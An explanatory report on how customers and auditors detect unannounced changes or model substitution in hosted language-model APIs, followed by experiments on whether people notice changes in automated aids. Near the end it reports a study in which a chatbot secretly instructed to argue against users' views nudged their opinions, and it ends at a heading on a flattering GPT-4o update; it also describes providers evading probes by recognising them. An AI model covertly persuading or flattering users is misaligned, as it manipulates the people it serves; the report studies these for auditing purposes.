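Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

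All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version nearly always answered that the number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. In their view, neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

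Chen and colleagues later revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite. A model that nearly always answered "prime" would have scored about 50%, well below the March score. The choice of composites probably explains the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are easy to recognize as composite because they end in an even digit or a 5.

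The prompt also told the model to reason step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so much of the decline came from the June version not following an instruction that had helped the March version.

The study's programming test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy problems to GPT-4 and ran its answers unedited. The share that worked fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put quotation marks around its code for display. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised formatting. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the earlier one, with 70% of its programs correct compared with 52%.

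Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. GPT-4 had become better at these programming problems, but software that ran its answers unedited would have failed far more often. A customer needs to know whether capability or behaviour has changed, because one line of code can remove quotation marks, but a lost capability may require a different model.

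OpenAI had labelled the two snapshots as different versions, so the study couldn't show whether a model ever changes without a new label.

### Comparing samples of text

A customer can look for unlabelled changes by sending the same prompts on two dates and testing whether the answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. They took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and collected about ten continuations of each fragment from each of the two models being compared.

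The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the character positions where they match. For example, "red box" and "red fox" match in six of seven positions. The test uses these counts to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the customer can check with a permutation test, as an operator does when comparing old inputs with new ones.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

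In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven produced text that differed from the output of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from Meta's version as much as a different model would. The endpoints of Together AI, one of the nine companies, passed every test. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the researchers disclose, and they say the company saw none of the results before publication.

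On programming problems, endpoints whose text differed more tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39), so a difference in text doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse.

Customers who can run a trusted copy of the model can also use the rank-based uniformity test. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test takes one answer per prompt from the API and about 100 from the local copy, then checks how the API's choice of words ranks among the copy's probabilities. Customers can't use it on closed models, because nobody outside the company has the weights.

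### Tracking the probability of a single token

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token and then picks one. The text shows only the token that was picked, so detecting a small change in the probabilities takes many answers. For example, if a model's probability of starting an answer with "The" falls from 60% to 58%, a customer who sees only text would need about 9,500 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

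Some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and a customer can read the change from those almost directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The figures vary slightly between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches and on different chips, so the customer averages several readings. The test statistic is

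S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probability before and after, and n is the number of tokens in the lists. A permutation test again shows how large S would be by chance.

The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models and compared three ways of detecting the alterations. A test's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. The costs are based on one answer per prompt every hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

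| Test | What the customer must see | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| One-token log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

Log probabilities revealed even a single step of further training, though all three tests had trouble detecting training that changed only a small adapter. The main drawback is limited access, since only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. Access can also become more restricted. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

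### Why a near-tie magnifies a small change

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* shows how to get similar sensitivity from text alone. Its method, B3IT, relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice.

A model gives each token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest one. If only tokens A and B matter, with scores a and b, then at temperature T

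P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)/T))

Suppose an update raises A's score by 0.01 on two prompts, one where A and B were tied and one where A was already 5 points ahead.

| Temperature | P(A), tied prompt: before → after | P(A), clear prompt: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 99.33% → 99.34% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

Dividing the model's scores by a small temperature magnifies small gaps between them. On the clear prompt, the model picks A both before and after the update, so lowering the temperature hides the change. But if the update slightly breaks the tie on the tied prompt, a low temperature turns the even split into a near-certain choice of one option.

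Computers round the scores, which creates exact ties that would otherwise almost never occur. Small variations between identical requests can then tip the choice either way. To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries will produce both 75% of the time. The researchers tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints.

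The customer then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later collects three new answers to each. If the model hasn't changed and the answers to each input split evenly between two options, the three new answers to one input will agree a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks. If the new answers agree for all five, the model has almost certainly changed.

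Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a benchmark of altered models. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, would cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Customers who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name.

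### Behavioural fingerprints

Border inputs are specific to one model, so a customer may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Stability Monitor, that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It sends 800 short requests and converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its content. Together, these lists form a fingerprint, which the system compares with an earlier one by energy distance. This is twice the average distance between answers in different fingerprints, minus the average distance between answers within each one.

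The system repeats this every few hours and accumulates evidence of a change. In trials on models they hosted themselves, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, version, numerical precision or the software that ran the model, and the next fingerprint revealed each change. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests.

Testers can also use the same prompts to compare hosts. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the open-weight model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra registered as a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable throughout. In December the system correctly flagged a change at another host, Parasail, although no one had updated the model. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

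### Testing resellers

Many customers buy access through resellers, also called relays, which pass requests on to other companies' models. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues report in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) that an audit of this market, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), found false claims about models on a meaningful scale.

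Miao and colleagues test a reseller with five simple questions that ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own favourites. The auditor puts each question to the official provider 1,000 times, then to the reseller 50 times. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives a p-value for each question.

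Some questions may not distinguish a particular pair of models, so averaging the p-values could bury the evidence. The researchers combine them with

C = average of tan[π(½ − p)]
combined p-value = ½ − arctan(C)/π

Suppose four questions give p = 0.5 and one gives p = 0.001. The four each contribute 0 and the fifth contributes 318, so the average, C, is 63.7 and the combined p-value is 0.005, which shows that one revealing question can be enough to detect a change.

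They tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, substituting each model for every other, for 240 substitutions in total. The average evidence distinguished all 240 from honest service. For the four models studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the official answers, which the auditor can reuse.

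The auditor can also estimate how often a reseller substitutes another model. If the official model picks 7 in 70% of its answers, a cheaper model does so in 20%, and the reseller's service does so in 45%, then half of the requests probably went to the cheaper model. In simulations with 50 answers per question, these estimates were typically off by about six percentage points when the true share was half.

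A reseller that serves the right model can still fail the test if it changes the settings. When the researchers asked DeepSeek Flash for a different style or format of answer, the test flagged it in 99% to 100% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, and passed at least 69% of the audits that included them. A failed test therefore shows that the customer isn't getting the official service, but doesn't prove fraud.

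Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tried a similar method on many more models, 165 in all. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. With 240 one-word answers, the method wrongly flagged genuine models 9.5% of the time and missed substitutes equally often. That is much worse than Miao and colleagues' result, probably in part because Bruckner compared small samples with each other instead of with 1,000 official answers per question.

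At that error rate, most flags could be false. If 20 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would flag about 18 of them and about 93 that served the right one, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A customer should repeat the test before accusing the provider.

### What hourly tracking found

The log-probability study checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. The researchers compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found the 37 suspected changes described earlier, which affected 29 endpoints at seven providers.

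| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined tracking time (years) | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Four others | 3 | 17 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the study tracked so many of them. But the rates also differ. At the average rate for all providers, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, and the chance of none would have been well under 1%. Even when a model's weights are public, a host can change the software, chips or numerical precision it uses to run them.

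The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change, so outsiders don't know what most of them were. At least one was probably trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a fix to the software that converts tokens into text. Two others were duplicates, because the same model changed on a free and a paid endpoint.

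### A procedure for a customer

Chishti and Oyinloye argue that companies should treat a hosted model like any other software they depend on, and test each update before adopting it. They can do this only if the old version stays available during testing, so the first step is to request a dated snapshot instead of an alias. Companies should also record their settings, since a change in temperature can be mistaken for a change in the model.

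A dated snapshot of a model can still run under different configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a code that OpenAI attaches to some answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months in spring 2026, they sent identical requests to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Each of the four dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different codes.

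Most of these differences may be harmless. One of the snapshots, GPT-4o from August 2024, returned 129 codes, yet the log-probability study found no change in it between June and December 2025. OpenAI has never published exactly what the codes mean and is now phasing them out, so customers need their own probes.

It makes sense for a customer to use two kinds of test. A cheap, sensitive test, such as one that uses log probabilities or border inputs, can run every day. A set of the customer's own tasks with known answers costs more to run but shows whether a change matters. After checking that the contract allows such testing, the customer should run both tests with the same account and settings it uses for ordinary requests.

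Next, the customer records a baseline by running the probes at different times of day for about two weeks and storing the full answers. The times vary because a busy server can give slightly different results from a quiet one. Once the provider withdraws a snapshot, the stored answers are the only record of how it behaved.

Comparing the baseline runs with each other shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, but only 2.8% differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. The customer can set the alarm threshold above that variation and wait a few days to see whether a change lasts. In the B3IT trial, a change counted only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four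 days afterwards.

After an alarm, the customer reruns its own tasks. Suppose an accounting firm uses a hosted model to read dates and amounts from invoices, and keeps 300 invoices as a test. Two baseline runs typically disagreed on 9 of them, but the new answers differ from the baseline on 36. Of these, 25 went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is (25 − 11)²/36, or 5.4, which is above the 3.84 threshold, so the decline is probably real.

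The firm then reads the 25 new errors and finds that 18 are correct dates in a different format. It adds a line of code to convert them, which leaves 7 broken invoices against 11 fixed ones. If the model had started misreading amounts instead, the firm would have had to rewrite its instructions, switch models or have staff check the results. In either case, it needs a new baseline for the changed endpoint.

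The firm should also rerun the invoices every month or so, even if no alarm has gone off. A test of the first token can miss a change that only shortens long answers, and a question about random numbers is unlikely to reveal that a new filter blocks certain invoices.

### What remains invisible

These tests work best on an API with fixed settings. In a chatbot, the provider may choose the model for each message, and users usually can't pin a snapshot or set the temperature. If the provider sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, a request for a random number will probably go to the small one every time, so the large model could change without affecting the test. Miao and colleagues' estimate of how often a reseller substitutes another model has the same weakness, because it assumes that every request is equally likely to go to the substitute.

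Two customers can also get different versions of a service at the same time. Ristea and Mavroudis note that providers may vary what they serve by region or account, or try a new version on some users first. A customer can test only its own account, so an auditor who finds no change there can't assure other customers that their versions haven't changed.

Models that produce hidden reasoning before answering are hard to test with a single token, because the first visible word comes after that reasoning. Bruckner left out models whose reasoning can't be turned off, along with some leading chat models that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer without showing any reasoning. B3IT failed on two endpoints for the same reason. It is still possible to compare complete answers, but this takes many more tokens.

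A provider that recognises the probes can send them to the old model and everything else to a new one. Bruckner argues that customers can prevent this by rewording simple questions and mixing them with ordinary requests, but hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprints survive rewording. *Log Probability Tracking* suggests that getting caught doing this would harm a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller.

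Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of probes can prove a model's identity to a customer if the provider has adjusted its system to pass them. They discuss an alternative, cryptographic attestation, in which the provider would run the model inside secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and configuration. Any change to these would alter the record, so attestation would reveal changes that no probe can find, but it requires expensive equipment and the provider's cooperation.

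## Whether people notice a change: experiments

Most people who use an AI system never run probes like these. They notice a change only when the answers seem worse, better or just different from what they are used to. For more than thirty years, psychologists have studied how well people notice such changes, mostly with simple automated aids instead of chatbots.

### What a perfect observer could do

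Suppose a tool has been right 90% of the time and an update lowers this to 80%. One user knows the old figure exactly, checks every answer and never forgets a result. She accepts a 5% risk of concluding that the tool has got worse when it hasn't, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it has. The number of answers she has to check is about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

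where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For this update, n is about 69. In 69 answers she would expect about 7 errors from the old version and 14 from the new one, so she should become suspicious at around 11. Smaller declines take far longer to detect:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Answers to check | Time at ten checked answers a day |
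|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 1 week |
| 85% | 252 | 3½ weeks |
| 87% | 670 | Just over 2 months |
| 89% | 5,700 | 19 months |

The CUSUM chart described earlier needed a similar number of cases, 50 to 140, to detect the same fall to 80%.

Few real users know a tool's old accuracy exactly. Someone who has to estimate it from experience needs to check about 157 answers from before the update and another 157 from after it to detect the fall to 80%, and answers accepted without checking don't count.

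### People who watch for a decline

People can detect a decline almost as well as a perfect observer when watching for one is their job. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned how reliable the aid was (75% or 90%) from 60 to 100 training cases. They then checked its verdicts on 100 more screens and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, by 5 points or not at all, and participants got no notice of any drop.

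The researchers fitted curves to the results. These are the chances, according to the curves, that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end of the 100 screens:

| Aid's starting accuracy | No change | Fall of 5 points | Fall of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

For falls from 90%, a statistical test that counted the errors in all 100 screens, with the same 9% rate of false alarms, would catch about 60% of the 5-point falls and 93% of the 10-point falls. The typical participant did about as well by the end, but after 20 screens the chance of having reported a 10-point fall was only 14%.

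Tan and colleagues also calculated how large a decline had to be for a typical participant to have a 50% chance of pressing the button within 100 screens. It was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. But participants also raised more than three times as many false alarms about the 75% aid, so they may have been readier to press the button rather than better at noticing small declines.

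Participants differed greatly in how readily they reported a change. When the 90% aid did not change, a participant one standard deviation more inclined than the typical one to press the button had a 39% chance of a false alarm. For a participant one standard deviation less inclined, that chance was about 1%, but the chance of reporting a 5-point fall was only 16%. A company that relies on complaints to find out about a bad update will hear mostly from users who report readily, whether or not anything has changed.

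### Deciding too early

People did much worse when they could choose how long to watch. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) asked 20 students to watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two coloured bins. It placed 25%, 50% or 75% of them correctly. Students pressed a button when they felt sure of the robot's reliability, which then rose, fell or stayed the same. They kept watching until they felt confident about the new level, then reported whether it was higher, lower or unchanged.

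The students decided after a median of five to seven objects, depending on the condition. They were right in 66.7% of trials with a large change (50 percentage points), 47.9% of those with a small change (25 points) and 36.1% of those with no change. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so the students did barely better than guessing when nothing had changed, and they reported a change in nearly two thirds of those trials.

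Part of the trouble was that six objects provide little information. Suppose an observer knows that the robot started at 50% and watches it place six objects. She answers "higher" if it places at least four correctly, "unchanged" if exactly three, and "lower" otherwise.

| Change in reliability | Observer who counts six objects | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 83% right | 50% right |
| 50% to 25% | 83% right | 47% right |
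| None | 31% right | 23% right |

This careful observer would be wrong in most trials with no change, because a robot with 50% reliability places exactly three of six objects correctly only 31% of the time. But across the three conditions she would be right 66% of the time, while the students were right only 40% of the time, so the students also made poor use of what they saw. Some may have misjudged the robot's original reliability, since they decided for themselves when they had seen enough of it. Furuya and colleagues did not record how long they watched.

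Students who watched for longer were right more often. But they did not watch for longer when the change was small, even though small changes take more observations to identify. Someone who declares a new version of a chatbot worse after trying half a dozen questions is also judging from too few observations.

### Estimates that lag behind

Participants in both of these experiments were asked to look for a change. In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), students were given no warning of one. They classified ships on a map with an automated aid. After each ship, they learned whether the aid had been right, then estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct. For some students, the aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. For others, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and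 then recovered.

The students' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind the aid's true accuracy and never fully caught up. Students who had been through a period when the aid's accuracy was low also gave lower estimates later, even after its accuracy had recovered.

Researchers have tried to explain such estimates with learning rules. The simplest kind moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result:

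new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets the speed of learning. No single value of α works well in every situation. With a high α, the estimate follows sudden changes but shifts too much after chance errors. Chance errors barely affect the estimate when α is low, but it then takes a long time to reflect a real decline. In the rule that best described the estimates of 240 people, from these experiments and a similar one, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly. She normally reports the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart.

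Here is how this works with invented speeds of 0.05 and 0.3, and a switch when the estimates differ by more than 30 points:

| What happens | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The aid makes an error | 86% | 63% | 86% |
| It makes another error | 81% | 44% | 44% |
| It gives a correct answer | 82% | 61% | 82% |

Two errors in a row cut her estimate in half, and one correct answer nearly restores it. Yet a tool that is right 90% of the time will make two errors in a row about once per 100 cases, even if it hasn't been updated. If its accuracy fell to 50%, her slow estimate would take about 40 cases to fall to 55%. She can therefore overreact to chance errors and still take a long time to accept a lasting change.

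The rule didn't fit everyone. Some people's estimates stayed the same for a long time and then jumped, as if they revised their opinion only when it was clearly wrong. Others showed no sign of learning, though some of them may not have been trying. This second group made up 7% to 47% of the participants the researchers could classify clearly, depending on the condition, and was especially common when accuracy fell only from 90% to 70%.

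People's beliefs about the aid also didn't fully determine whether they followed it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted its advice more often when they thought it was more reliable than they were. But after a period of low accuracy, their estimates and behaviour diverged. A survey that asks users how accurate a tool is may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

### Trust that doesn't follow accuracy

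In many experiments, researchers ask participants about their trust in a system instead of its accuracy. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, showed people 300 images of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, and asked which colour was more common. An automated aid made a recommendation for each image. For one group its accuracy rose in six steps from 50% to 100%, and for another it fell from 100% to 50%. The researchers told participants that the aid's accuracy might vary, but never told them whether an answer was right.

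Trust fell in the group whose aid got worse, but also in the group whose aid improved from chance level to perfect reliability. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% reliability, and trust rose as it improved. The researchers concluded that trust is hard to win back after people have used an unreliable system.

Another possible explanation is that participants got no feedback, so they could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them. Suppose a participant gets 70% of images right on her own. An aid that is right half the time will agree with her on 50% of images, and a perfect one will agree on 70%, so even a perfect aid will seem to her to be wrong 30% of the time. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they ask about something they don't know well.

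In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise images with an automated aid and rated their trust in it after each of 40 attempts. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, and they reduced it most when the final result was also bad. A user who catches most of a tool's mistakes in time may therefore lose less trust than one who suffers the consequences, even if the tool has become equally unreliable for both.

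Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the colour task with a more direct measure of behaviour. The 80 participants answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answers. Their trust in the aid did not change, whether it improved or got worse. But when the aid's recommendation differed from their answer, they were more likely to switch to it as the aid improved, and less likely as the aid got worse.

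The pattern could arise even if people sensed nothing, though they seem to have sensed the change without being able to report it. Suppose a participant is right on 70% of images. When she and the aid disagree, she switches to its answer 60% of the time if her own was wrong, because she tends to be less sure of wrong answers, but only 40% of the time if it was right. With these same habits, she switches in 60% of disagreements with a perfect aid, because she is wrong in all of them, but in 46% of disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, because she is right in 70% of them.

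In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people did the colour task and learned the correct answer after every image, but their trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy. People who began with the perfect aid trusted it more than the other group did throughout, even when it had become no better than chance. Their scores fell along with its accuracy, and more steeply than the other group's scores rose, which suggests that they kept following its advice.

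This seems to conflict with the ship experiments, where feedback changed people's estimates, but the studies asked different questions. Hutchinson's students had to give a new probability after every ship, which forced them to think about the latest result. Holland and Neyedli asked participants every ten images whether they agreed that they could trust the system. Someone can know that a tool is making more mistakes and still give the same answer. First impressions may also affect a general attitude more than a forecast of the next answer.

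### Complacency

People can stop checking an aid that has worked well for a long time, which psychologists call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

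After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. But when watching the engine was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the system was. So in this study, complacency came from having other tasks to attend to as well as from the system's steady performance. The scratch-inspection participants had only the aid and its screens to think about, which may be one reason they did so well.

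Complacency also delays the discovery of a change, because people check fewer answers. A bad update can therefore go unnoticed for longer when the old version was good. Someone who gets 50 answers a day and checks ten of them could detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% in about a week, after acting on about 55 unchecked wrong answers. If months of good results led her to check only two a day, she would need about five weeks and would act on about 330.

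### New reasons for the same advice

An update can change how a system explains its advice without changing the advice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked people to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous with help from a model. For each mushroom, the model highlighted the two features that had most influenced its prediction, such as cap texture. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers said they were updating the model. For the next 15, the explanations used the same features as before for one group, about half the same features for a second, and almost entirely different ones for a third. All three groups received the same recommendations.

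Even after the researchers had told everyone about the update, participants whose explanations had changed noticed the difference only slightly. Among the 361 participants whose answers the researchers analysed, the two groups with changed explanations rated the change in the features about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the group whose explanations had stayed the same. A randomly chosen person from a changed group would give a higher rating than one from the unchanged group only about 56% of the time. For the group with almost entirely new features, the result was also compatible with no difference.

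Participants followed the advice equally often in all three groups. Among the 98 people who had understood the old model best, those who perceived a larger change tended to believe the new version was more accurate. They had no evidence for this, since they received no feedback and the predictions were the same in every group. Wang and Yin also cite earlier research in which novices expected an AI model to correct its errors on its own. Users who notice a change may therefore assume it is an improvement.

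Knowledge of the subject made some difference in a second experiment, in which people predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Their trust changed depending on whether the new explanations fitted common sense better or worse than the old ones. For example, income seemed relevant to them, but the month in which a borrower had opened a first credit account did not. An explanation that looks sensible can reassure people without showing that the model is right. Although their trust changed, people followed the model's advice about equally often.

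People may also fail to notice when the cases change but the model doesn't. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on a model more when cases were unlike its training data, although models are often less accurate on such cases. People who most need a model's help may also have the most trouble checking its answers.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The experiment closest to ordinary chatbot use changed what the chatbot argued, not how often it was right. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had people use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to groups and secretly changed the chatbot's system prompt for one group. For the next eight weeks, that group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal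 basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally.

The instruction moved opinion only slightly, by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to about 1 percentage point for the instruction and about 21 for the conversation.

Users noticed the alteration to some extent. At the end of the eight weeks, people with the altered chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 points higher for "feeling biased", than people with the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and had sent about as many messages, so an operator watching usage figures would have seen no sign of a problem.

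These averages don't show that individual users could tell what had happened. If you picked one user from each group at random, the one with the altered chatbot would give the higher persuasion rating only about 54% of the time. One reason is that 40% of the users with the altered chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. If only the users who saw its arguments reacted to them, their ratings rose by about a quarter of a point. That is still small compared with the reaction to the openly persuasive conversation, which was about twelve times the average reaction to the hidden instruction.

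The questions were about how the chatbot seemed, not whether it had changed since the first four weeks. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. But Velez and colleagues designed the instruction to be hard to notice, and a second AI model removed some of the clumsier insertions before users saw them, so a careless change to a system prompt could be much more obvious.

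### From the laboratory to everyday work

The experiments differ in two conditions that matter a great deal outside the laboratory.

| Experiment | What participants knew about possible changes | Whether they could tell if each answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | They had to watch for a decline | Yes, they checked each one |
| Furuya and colleagues | They had to watch for a rise or fall | Yes, they saw where each object went |
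| Hutchinson and colleagues | No warning of when accuracy changed | Yes, they got feedback each time |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Accuracy might vary | No |
| Wang and Yin | The researchers announced the update | No |

Most people at work are in a worse position to notice a change than any of the participants in the table. They don't expect one, and unlike the players in Bansal and colleagues' online game, they rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right.

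The changes in most of these experiments were also larger than many real ones. Furuya's robot gained or lost at least 25 percentage points whenever it changed, and Hutchinson's aid lost at least 20. If people struggle to notice changes that large, they are unlikely to notice a fall from 90% to 87% in ordinary use. Even the attentive participants in the scratch experiment missed nearly half of the declines from 90% to 85%.

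Real users, however, have some advantages over these participants. They have more at stake, and they may work with a tool for years, while most of the participants had an hour or less with an aid they had never seen before. The errors in the ship and robot experiments also came at random, whereas real systems tend to fail on particular kinds of cases, so an expert who knows the pattern can learn far more from a single error.

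Suppose a radiologist uses a program that is right 90% of the time overall but almost never misses a large tumour. Large tumours make up 5% of her cases. After an update, the program misses 20% of them and is otherwise unchanged, so its overall accuracy falls by one point. Someone who only counted errors would need about 5,700 checked cases to detect the drop. But a single missed large tumour is enough to make the radiologist suspicious, and she has an 83% chance of seeing a miss within about 160 cases, which would include eight large tumours. If the old version missed one large tumour in 1,000, it would have had less than a 1% chance of missing any of those eight.

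This works only if she still looks at the scans herself. When she is busy, large tumours are probably the first cases she will stop checking, because she has never seen the program get one wrong.

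## Whether users notice a change: chatbots and coding tools in service

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from companies' public accounts of updates that went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several, with dates. In each case, the company's tests missed or underrated the problem before release, and users' reports helped reveal it.

### The flattering GPT-4o

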